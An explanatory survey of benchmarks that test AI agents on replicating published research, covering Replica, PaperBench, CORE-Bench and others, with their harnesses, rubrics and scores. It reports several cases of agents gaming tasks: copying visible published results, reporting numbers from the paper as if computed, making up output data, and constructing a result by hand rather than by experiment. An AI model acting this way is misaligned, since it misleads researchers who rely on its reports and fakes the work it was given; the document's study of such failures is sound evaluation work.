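# Replicating Published Papers as a Test of AI Agents, and the Problem of Benchmarks Built by the Developer

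## What does it mean for an AI agent to replicate a paper, and why is this used as a test?

Replicating a paper means rebuilding its experiment from the written description and seeing whether it produces the same results. Scientists do this to check one another's work. In the past few years, several research groups have also used replication to test AI agents, mostly with papers in machine learning and the social sciences, where much of the work is running code on data. In August 2026, for instance, the company Inherent reported that Faraday, a small agent it had trained on such tasks, outscored two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

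### The parts of a test

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans towards a goal and works "with little to no human oversight".

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Inherent's own test, Replica. The agent receives a machine-learning paper with one results figure blacked out, but with the caption and the rest of the text intact. It has sixty minutes, a one-seventh share of a data-centre graphics chip and an internet connection to produce the missing figure by experiment. For example, one paper from 2002 is about recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, and the missing figure shows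 networks that have learned to emit regular rectangular pulses. The agent has to work out from the text how to build such a network, then write the code, train the network and plot its output. If an experiment is too big for an hour, the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version.

To do any of this, the model needs software that passes its commands to the computer, returns the output, keeps the history and ends the run when time is up. This software is called the harness, or the scaffold in *PostTrainBench* (2026) and many other papers. The choice of harness affects scores considerably. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in three harnesses on the same kind of task and got clearly better results in one of them, where the model also used far more text per run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of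 "an agent" as a test of the model and harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Testers usually make several runs per task because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The baseline is the system they compare a new one with.

Testers score the pulse figure with a rubric, a marking scheme that splits the task into criteria and scores each separately. Replica's rubrics cover five things: how closely the new figure resembles the old one, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it cheated. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of the same name, which arranges its rubrics as trees. The tips are narrow pass-or-fail requirements,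 and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch holds a requirement of weight 3 that the agent met and one of weight 1 that it missed, the branch scores 0.75. Repeating this calculation up the tree gives a single score for the paper.

Starace and colleagues found that an expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt this way. Most such benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that reads the agent's work and scores it, usually against the rubric. Anthropic recommends frequently checking these judges against human experts.

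Post-training is further training of an existing model. The relevant kind here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring runs more likely. The same set of tasks can be used for both training and testing, so developers hold some tasks out of training and use them only for tests. Even held-out tasks can be contaminated, which means that their papers, code or answers are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test. The paper on rectangular pulses, for example, had been public for more than twenty years when Inherent used it, so it could have been in the model's training data.

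### Reproduction, replication and new data

Reproduction means getting a paper's results again with the authors' code and data. Replication means rebuilding the experiment from its description, without the authors' code, as in the pulse task. A replication may also use new data. For example, a team that doubts a survey finding can ask different people the same questions.

Reproduction shows that a paper's code yields the published numbers, but the code may still be wrong. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an economics paper whose code assigned the same race value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Running that code would have produced the published result, but the main findings changed significantly once the reproducers corrected the error. Someone who rewrites the analysis from the paper's text might avoid such a mistake. Neither method tests whether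 the finding holds outside the original sample, which requires new data.

Researchers disagree on what "reproduction" and "replication" mean. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found research communities using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the original data and code and replicability to new data, which leaves no obvious name for rewriting the code but keeping the data. Kohler and colleagues do this and call it reproduction. Starace and colleagues call their from-scratch task replication, but *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) lists the same benchmark under reproducibility. The computing society ACM currently awards its "Results Replicated" badge when an independent group gets the same result with its own materials, which matches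 the usage here. However, ACM swapped its two definitions in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older badges mean the reverse. Checking what the agent was given is therefore a safer way to interpret a reported score than relying on the label.

### Why papers attract test designers, and why they are hard to grade

A published paper already contains its results, so nobody has to solve the task first to know what a good result looks like. This means tasks take little work to produce. Inherent made 310 tasks from 100 papers by using a language model to find and black out figures, then checking the output by hand. Replicating a paper is also real work, and Starace and colleagues estimate that each of their papers would take a human expert at least several days.

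The third attraction of replication as a test is that papers leave out details. Falck and colleagues write that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it. It may omit a training setting, a data-cleaning step, or what the researchers did when their first attempt failed. An agent has to fill such gaps with sensible guesses and test them, which is closer to research than following complete instructions.

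Those gaps also make the result hard to grade. If the agent's curve differs from the published one, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may have made a reasonable choice where the text gave none. Kohler and colleagues traced the causes of such mismatches in social-science papers that human checkers had already reproduced with the authors' code. They attributed most of the errors to methods that the papers had not fully specified, followed by misunderstandings by the agents. A language model did the tracing, so the split is rough, but human checkers have similar trouble. SCORE, a large programme that checked social and behavioural research, reproduced the published result precisely for 77% of papers whose authors had shared data and code, and for 11% of those where the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration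 Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

An agent can also produce a matching figure without doing the experiment. In one run on the pulse task, the network at first failed to learn, and the agent's coding tool tried to construct the network by hand instead of training it, which could have given the right figure. Kohler and colleagues found that in early versions of their set-up, agents that could see the published results often just copied them.

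Designers have dealt with the gaps in opposite ways. Starace and colleagues fill some in. They wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took weeks per paper, and they give the agent a sheet of the authors' clarifications. This is fairer to the agent but removes part of what made the task interesting. Falck and colleagues leave the gaps open. They hide the original figure from the model that writes the rubric, so that the criteria follow the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges, and they let the judge inspect the agent's whole process. The grade then depends more on what the judge considers a reasonable choice.

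### Two reasons for testing

One reason to have agents replicate papers is to learn how well AI can do research. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to reproduce existing work a necessary step towards agents that do new research, which does not mean it is sufficient. AI research gets special attention because agents that can do it could speed up AI development. Starace and colleagues offer PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to track dangerous capabilities. Whether a high score shows research skill is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

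The other reason is to check published science at scale, which is slow for humans. Hu and colleagues note that one effort needed 347 social scientists to reproduce 110 papers, and that another spent more than five years on 100 psychology studies. SCORE involved 865 researchers. They tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the same results for 74%. When they repeated 164 papers' studies with new data, 49% replicated. Agents that could do some of this reliably would let authors test their own work before submission and let journal editors check submissions. Missing data would still be an obstacle, since SCORE found data available for only 24% of the 600 papers it looked at.

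These two aims call for different papers. A tester who wants to measure ability prefers results that are known to hold, so that any failure is due to the agent. But a test of whether an agent can check science has to include papers whose results don't hold, because the agent must be able to notice them. CORE-Bench contains only reproducible work, so it doesn't penalise an agent that never doubts a paper. In REPRO-Bench, half of the 112 papers have recognisable errors or inconsistencies, and in ReplicatorBench the claim failed to replicate in 19 of 39 cases.

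### How much the agent is handed

Falck and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by how much of the original work the agent receives. The agent receives the most in benchmarks that supply a finished reproduction. The easiest level of CORE-Bench, for instance, provides the complete output of a successful run of the original code, and the agent only needs to find the right numbers in it. Falck and colleagues give REPRO-Bench as their example of this category, but Hu and colleagues describe REPRO-Bench as a harder task, in which the agent receives the paper, the data, the code and a list of main findings, and must rate the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

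That makes REPRO-Bench one of the tests that give the agent code and data to run, as do the middle and hardest levels of CORE-Bench. At the middle level, the agent has a file that sets up the right software automatically. At the hardest, it has only the authors' instructions, and must install everything and find the right command. CORE-Bench takes its code and data from CodeOcean, a website for runnable research code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that this favours projects that were already easy to reproduce.

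*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, a benchmark that deletes one to five functions (named blocks of a program) from a paper's code. The agent must rewrite them using the paper as its guide. The task gets closer to full replication as more functions are deleted. The benchmark also removes the numerical results from the paper's text.

Kohler and colleagues give agents the original data, a description of the methods and empty results tables to fill in, but not the paper or any of its code. In PaperBench, agents get the paper and the authors' clarifications, but they must write all the code themselves without looking at the authors' code. A result counts only if the agent's program produces it again on a fresh machine. Replica gives agents the paper with one figure removed.

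A replication can use new data whether or not the agent is given existing code. In ReplicatorBench, the agent must search the web for a suitable new dataset and write its analysis plan in advance. The designers supply the new data for the analysis itself, with or without existing code.

A benchmark is usually harder to score automatically when it gives the agent less to work with. Falck and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between ease of evaluation and construct validity.

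| Benchmark | Built by | Papers | How a run gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Siegel and colleagues | 90 | Every answer must fall within the range expected from three manual runs |
| REPRO-Bench | Hu and colleagues | 112 | The agent's verdict must match the one drawn from a human report |
| AutoExperiment | Kim and colleagues | 4 | Results must lie within 5% of those from the original code |
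| Social-science tables | Kohler and colleagues | 48 | A program compares each table cell with the published value |
| PaperBench | Starace and colleagues | 20 | A model judge applies 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria across the set |
| Replica | Falck and colleagues | 100 | A model judge scores five dimensions from 0 to 1 and averages them |
| ReplicatorBench | Nguyen and colleagues | 39 | Automatic checks and a model judge compare 3,128 steps with human replications |

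Kohler and colleagues partly avoid the trade-off because a program can compare the cells of a regression table one by one. A figure such as the one with the rectangular pulses has no cells to compare, and an hour-long, scaled-down experiment may not be able to match its values anyway.

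## How well do agents do when they are given the authors' code or data?

Agents can now rerun working research code with few errors. When they have the data but must write the analysis themselves, they usually get the direction of a result right but often miss the exact number.

### CORE-Bench and its correction

Siegel and colleagues score each CORE-Bench task by asking the agent questions about the output of a paper's code. The agent might have to report a neural network's accuracy after its tenth pass through the training data, or the correlation between two quantities in a particular plot. Each task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing, and the agent must answer every question correctly to pass. The benchmark has 181 questions about 90 papers, and half of the papers are for testing only.

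In September 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a harness called CORE-Agent. It solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level, where it only had to read the output, and 21% at the hardest, where it had to run the code. Siegel and colleagues had made CORE-Agent in a few days from a general-purpose harness, AutoGPT, mainly by adding hints and a check on the format of the answers. In unmodified AutoGPT, GPT-4o solved under 7% of the tasks at the hardest level. Agents often got stuck installing software libraries, sometimes retrying the same one until they reached the $4 cost limit per task.

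The CORE-Bench team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that the team first ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, where it scored 42% at the hardest level. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, and it scored 78%. Carlini also found errors in the automatic grading, and correcting them raised the score to 95%. The change of harness therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 53 points gained and the grading corrections for roughly 17, though the same grading errors may also have lowered the CORE-Agent score.

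One of the errors was statistical. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. But if all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, so an agent fails if its answer differs even in the last decimal place. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

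Other questions were ambiguous, and Opus 4.5 had given valid answers that the designers hadn't expected. The team manually regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. That left two real failures. Kapoor says that such errors were much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%. A slightly strict grader has little effect on scores when most runs fail anyway, but it can limit the highest possible score once most succeed. Kapoor describes rechecking only answers that the program had marked wrong, so any answer it had wrongly accepted would still count as correct.

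The change of harness did not help every model. These are the scores with automatic grading, before any corrections:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team doesn't know why. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weak models but hold back strong ones. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher score. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the 78% run cost $87, while the Opus 4.5 runs that scored 42% each cost more than $150.

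"Solved" applies to a fairly easy kind of reproduction. Siegel and colleagues chose code that runs in under 45 minutes from a simple command, and asked agents to reproduce only selected results from each paper. Kapoor expects real papers to be harder for both reasons. The team had kept a private test set of other papers for when agents passed 80%, and said it would now open that set.

### Social-science papers with their original files

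CORE-Bench's code comes from CodeOcean already packaged with the software it needs. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested agents on files as authors more often leave them. They took 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication and wrote 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient or reading a value off a plot. They kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, so that a wrong answer would be the agent's fault. The exceptions are ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced from the files. They removed titles and authors' names from the files and blocked web search.

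Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent harness, got 62.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex. A paper has about four tasks on average and counts as fully reproduced only if the agent gets all of them right, so Claude Code fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers and Codex 35.8%.

Much of the gap between Claude Code and Codex came from getting the code to run. Many of the packages relied on software that wasn't installed or pointed to folders on the author's computer. Claude Code worked around these problems every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, even though its prompt included extra guidance on building a script that runs. When Codex produced an answer, it was right 75.5% of the time.

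Two checks suggest that any memory of the papers from training had little effect on the agents' accuracy. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to identify the papers from the anonymous files, Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all right for 11.1% of the papers, and Codex for none. Accuracy was also about the same for papers published before and after each model's training data ended.

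Seeing titles and authors did seem to help agents on CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% on the original versions of its 28 social-science papers, which included these details. Without them, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that scores on the original version partly measure retrieval of known answers. That is plausible, and would also apply to the 95% score. However, Codex also failed to finish 16.7% of tasks when the details were removed, up from none. Recall would explain this change, since an agent that can recall an answer doesn't need working code, but removing the names may also have removed something that helped the code to run.

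Alizadeh and colleagues then added the published paper to the files. In another test, they gave the agents the paper and asked them to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
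| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and request to match it | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy rose a little for Claude Code and considerably for Codex, which gave up less often. But on the tasks with missing data or code, both agents began to report numbers taken from the paper as if they had computed them. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of this to the request to match the paper. But Claude Code did no worse with the request than without it, so seeing the paper was enough to cause the problem. There are only ten impossible tasks, each run three times, so the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% is two attempts out of thirty. Ten tasks are also too few to change the overall score much, even though noticing that a result can't be reproduced is a large part of checking science.

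### Flags from thousands of economics papers

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language-model workflow to every replication package (the code and data that authors publish with an article) they could download from five leading economics journals. Unlike benchmark designers, they did not know the right answers in advance. The workflow reran the calculations in 4,452 packages, compared the output with the published findings, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

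A discrepancy here is a mismatch between the rerun calculation and what the article or its appendix reports. The paper's abstract and introduction don't separate trivial mismatches from ones that change a conclusion, and they give no count of flags that a person has confirmed. Schwartz and colleagues also use the rerun to check whether the workflow has understood the original code, so some of the mismatches may be the workflow's own mistakes. They are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and the results for appendices are less complete than those for articles. The 78% is therefore not an error rate for published economics. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.)

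The share of papers with at least one flag also depends on how many numbers the workflow compares. The economics and political-science papers that Kohler and colleagues used have 296 table cells on average. If each number had an independent 0.5% chance of failing to match, a paper with 296 numbers would have a 1 − 0.995²⁹⁶, or about 77%, chance of at least one mismatch. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows that many papers can be flagged even when the error rate per number is low.

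Studies that count differently get very different figures. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports a human check of 110 papers from leading economics and political-science journals. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible, although about 25% of the studies had coding errors beyond minor issues such as missing packages. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an automated workflow that succeeded from start to finish on 87% of 92 studies and failed on the rest because of incomplete materials. The workflow checked at most three estimates per paper, so it had far fewer chances to find a mismatch than a comparison of everything in an article and its appendix would.

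Most of the problems that agents flag may also be minor. The economist Tyler Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026) cites an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a research-verification firm. Several AI models reviewed 100 papers that the top five economics journals had recently accepted, and a human reviewer looked over them for serious errors. The exercise raised 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. This was a general review, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Schwartz and colleagues.

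The workflow also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an article counts even if only one of its many estimates changed that much, and an estimate close to zero can double without mattering much.

### Data without the code

Kohler and colleagues gave agents the data for 48 papers but no code. This tests whether a paper describes its analysis well enough for someone else to repeat it, which rerunning the authors' code does not.

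GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, did best of the seven combinations of model and harness. Of its regression coefficients, 91% had the same sign as the original, compared with 78% for the worst combination. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval, but only 43% came within 2% of the published number.

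These percentages leave out numbers the agent never produced. The best agent produced 81% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 74% of all the coefficients in the papers.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was tested in both this study and the one by Alizadeh and colleagues, so comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the authors' code helps. With the code, it got 93.4% of tasks right. Without the code, 85% of its coefficients had the right sign, but only 34% came within 2% of the published value. The two studies used different papers and scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

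The harness affected accuracy here too. GPT-5.4 matched the sign of 91% of coefficients in OpenCode, 85% in Codex and 78% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness. Unlike on CORE-Bench, the better result cost more. An OpenCode run took 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper on average, compared with 8 minutes and $1.11 for mini-SWE-agent. Kohler and colleagues therefore warn that differences in accuracy may partly reflect how much computing each agent used.

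The errors that Kohler and colleagues attributed to gaps in the papers are hard to separate from the agents' own mistakes. One paper, for example, didn't say that its dataset coded Democrats as 200. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a poor match, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and did better. Both agents faced the same gap, but it counted as a cause of error only when an agent guessed wrong. This is why stronger agents seem to be less affected by badly described methods. Other errors came from missing data and from faulty summaries of the methods, which a language model had written before the agents started. Some of the largest mismatches were only differences in units, with results in cents where the paper used dollars.

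Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade across runs, on a scale where an A means within 2% of the original and a B within 20%. But about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs by the same agent. One run is probably enough to tell whether a finding broadly holds up, but a small difference between two agents' scores could easily be noise.

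### Removing the code piece by piece

AutoExperiment deletes functions from a paper's code to test agents on cases between having all the code and having none. Kim and colleagues deleted functions averaging 26 lines each from the code of machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated.

The scores are from 2025 and are for models that are now old. With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o passed 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

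Much of this fall follows from multiplying probabilities. If GPT-4o has a 35.3% chance of restoring any one function, its chance of restoring two is 0.353 × 0.353, or 12.5%, and its chance of restoring five is about 0.5%. The measured rate for two functions is lower, at 8.5%, perhaps because deleting a function also removes clues to the others. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer a missing function from the surrounding code. With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it. With four missing and no paper, it failed every task. So the one-function version mostly tests whether an agent can read code, and the paper's text becomes important only as more code is removed.

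The same arithmetic shows roughly how far reproduction is from replication, even for much better agents. An agent that restored each function correctly 95% of the time would pass 77% of tasks with five functions missing. The largest of the four projects contributed 33 functions to the benchmark, and the agent would restore all of them only 18% of the time.

Agents can do better than this by testing their work and fixing mistakes. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the one-function tasks when it had to follow a fixed series of steps, and 35.3% when it could choose its own steps and debug. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent then got the code working, but only 18.6% of runs ended with code that was also correct. An agent can see that its code has crashed, but it may not notice when the code runs and gives the wrong number, especially if the published number is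 hidden.

Even with five functions missing, agents in AutoExperiment still have the rest of the authors' code and the exact command that runs the experiment, while agents in PaperBench have neither.

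## How well do agents do when they must rebuild the work from the paper?

Agents given only the paper usually complete part of the work but rarely reproduce the paper's result. In an October 2026 test of ten recent agents on 93 papers, the best agent earned 59% of the marks on average and fully replicated 13 papers. Figures from other tests range from under 5% to over 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the testers ran and marked the tests.

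### What PaperBench asks for

Starace and colleagues chose their 20 papers from the talks and "spotlights" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. To write each rubric, they split the paper's main contributions into finer requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. For example, a requirement might be that the agent has trained a particular model on a particular dataset with the settings the paper lists.

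The agent gets the paper, the clarifications, a machine with one GPU, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, which some of the experiments need. It never sees the rubric. It may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and gave zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used them.

The agent must submit a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. The testers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script for up to 12 hours, so that they can distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed into a file. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. That is very short for the experiments in a leading machine-learning paper, so most submissions probably contained only a small part of them.

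The model judge then marks three types of requirement. It checks whether the code looks correct ("code development"), whether the script ran a given step ("execution"), and whether the output agrees with the paper ("result match"). An agent that delivers no script gets zero for execution and result match. A result match doesn't always need the exact number; one example only requires the agent's results to show that a forecasting method gets worse in every set-up when one term is removed.

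Replication means matching the results, so a rubric could consist of result matches alone. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give agents credit for partial progress.

### How the marks become one score

Here is a small rubric with invented requirements and weights. Suppose a paper presents a way to shrink a neural network and claims the small network is as accurate as the large one. A side experiment tests the method with one step left out.

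| Branch | Requirement | Weight within branch | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim (weight 3) | The code for the method is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | The script trains and tests both networks | 1 | 1 |
| | The two networks are equally accurate | 2 | 0 |
| Side experiment (weight 1) | The code for the shortened method is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | The script runs the shortened method | 1 | 0 |
| | Accuracy falls as the paper reports | 1 | 0 |

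The main claim scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50. The side experiment scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The paper's score is (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.33) / 4 = 0.46, or 46%, even though the agent matched none of the paper's results.

Multiplying along the branches gives each requirement's share of the total score. The main result is worth 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%, while each requirement in the side experiment is worth 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%. PaperBench weights requirements by their importance to the paper, not their difficulty, so an agent can gain a lot of credit by meeting a requirement that is important but easy.

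The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of the paper scores. The smallest rubric has 94 nodes (requirements and branches together) and the largest has 2,551, so a single pass counts for far more in some papers than in others. Starace and colleagues accept that 20 papers are few, but point out that the benchmark tests 8,316 separate requirements. However, requirements for the same paper are often passed or failed together. If the training code is broken, for example, every result that depends on it will be wrong. The effective sample size for judging how an agent would do on other papers is therefore closer to 20 than to 8,316.

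### The 2025 scores and the human comparison

Starace and colleagues ran six models in a simple harness called BasicAgent, three times on each paper, with a 12-hour limit per run. They then reran three of the models in a variant called IterativeAgent.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not run |
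| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not run |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not run |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

In BasicAgent, the model decides when to stop. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. IterativeAgent removes the option to stop and tells the model to work in small steps. This nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but lowered Claude's, so which model came first depended on the harness. Because IterativeAgent changes both the stopping rule and the instructions, we can't tell from the scores which change mattered. Starace and colleagues suspect that the instructions suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have outscored them in a version of BasicAgent that only prevented it from stopping early.

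Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one took part in the human comparison. For each of four papers, three people who felt confident about that paper tried independently to replicate it. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

On the three papers that humans worked on for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day of work. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it uses their best attempt out of three but o1's average over three runs.

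Capable people with two full days of working time, some of it spent waiting for experiments, missed more than half of the marks on PaperBench. Even the original authors' code would score below 100%, because it is often incomplete or has bugs. A score of 40% is therefore much better than it sounds. But the human score comes from three papers, so it can't be used as a pass mark for scores on all 20.

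### Later scores under the same name

Running o1 once cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the whole set, and the judge added about $66 per paper. Partly because of this cost, later users have often run a smaller version of the benchmark.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.2-Codex that the model had beaten all of OpenAI's earlier models on PaperBench. OpenAI used only the ten of the 20 papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and it switched off web browsing. The result shows progress among OpenAI's models, but it isn't comparable with the scores from early 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI no longer listed PaperBench among the tests of AI self-improvement in its card for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that Inherent later compared with Faraday. OpenAI instead used tests of debugging, machine-learning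 competitions and changes to its own code.

The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists a much higher score, 63.5%, for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is the site's only PaperBench entry, and it omits which variant of the benchmark was used and who ran the test.

Scores depend heavily on which version of PaperBench is used. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the code development requirements. The agent in the invented example would get 100% on it, because both pieces of code were correct. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

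For o1, Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between scores on the two versions. Their fitted line predicts a full score of 5 percentage points plus 0.45 times the Code-Dev score. If Kimi's 63.5% came from Code-Dev, the same line would predict a full score of about 34%. A line fitted to one old model doesn't reliably predict a new model's score, but it shows that the choice of version alone could change the score by about 30 points.

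*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cut the test down further, using a "lite" subset of Code-Dev and stopping each run after an hour, on the grounds that the original agents had gained little after that. This saves money, but the time limit is based on a weakness of early-2025 models. A newer model that could make good use of ten more hours would get no credit for it.

Newer models may also have been trained on the original code, which is online for almost all of the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for this to have affected the models of the time, but warned that it could inflate later scores. Turning off the browser stops an agent from looking up the code during a run, but doesn't help if the code was in the model's training data.

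### Physics, astrophysics and the social sciences

PaperBench covers only machine learning, where most experiments use the same few programming tools. In other sciences, an agent may also need to know how a telescope's data are organised or which approximation suits a physical system.

*PRBench* has 30 physics tasks in which an agent must turn a paper's methods into working code and reproduce its numbers. Physicists tested each task by doing the reproduction themselves, which provided correct results for comparison. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% on average. No agent completed any task from start to finish. The agents did particularly badly on code correctness and data accuracy. They implemented formulas incorrectly and could not debug failing simulations, and some made up output data.

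With the original code and data, the same model in the same harness fully reproduced 35.8% of the social-science papers that Alizadeh and colleagues used, compared with none when it had to rebuild physics simulations without code. Physics simulations may well be harder than regressions, so the lack of code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison is useful because results for the same model and harness on both kinds of task are rare.

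ReplicationBench, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, each built around one important result. Astrophysics suits this kind of test because researchers often work with public archives of observations, so an agent can redo an analysis without a laboratory. The researchers who wrote the papers helped write the tasks, and the benchmark grades agents on whether they followed the original method as well as whether they got the right answer. The best models scored under 20%, but they were 2025 models, so the figure is probably out of date.

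ReplicatorBench uses new data, so a correct replication may contradict the paper. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare the agent's work, from finding data to interpreting the result, with that of human replicators rather than with the published number. They tested four models in their own harness. The agents were fairly good at designing and running the analysis but had trouble finding suitable new data. Because the designers supply the data for the later stages, an agent can do well there even after failing to find data, which would have stopped it in a real replication.

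### PaperBenchX

Researchers at UniPat AI, with advisers from Peking University, tested newer models on a wider set of papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes 93 tasks from 93 papers, in fields such as antenna design, photonics (the control of light in small devices), chemistry, biology and robotics. The paper calls this reproduction, but it is replication in the sense used here because the agents don't get the original papers' code.

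Each task centres on one claim. The agent gets the paper, a description of what to simulate and what evidence to deliver, and the specialist software for the field. It might have to build an antenna in an electromagnetic simulator or calculate the energy levels of electrons in a crystal. Time limits run from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. The agent can see the numbers in the paper, so it usually knows what result it is aiming for. It has to deliver a program that produces the result by a valid method.

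To check this, Wu and colleagues delete all output from the agent's run, rerun its program on a clean machine without internet access and mark only what the program produces there. In their comparison of benchmarks, they give PaperBench no credit for this sort of check. That seems harsh, since Starace and colleagues also rerun every submission to PaperBench, although they also give marks for code that merely looks right.

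An expert carried out each replication before it became a task, and two others reviewed it. The whole set took more than 1,000 hours of expert work. The tasks are therefore feasible with the software and computing power provided, but there are no scores for humans working under the same time limits.

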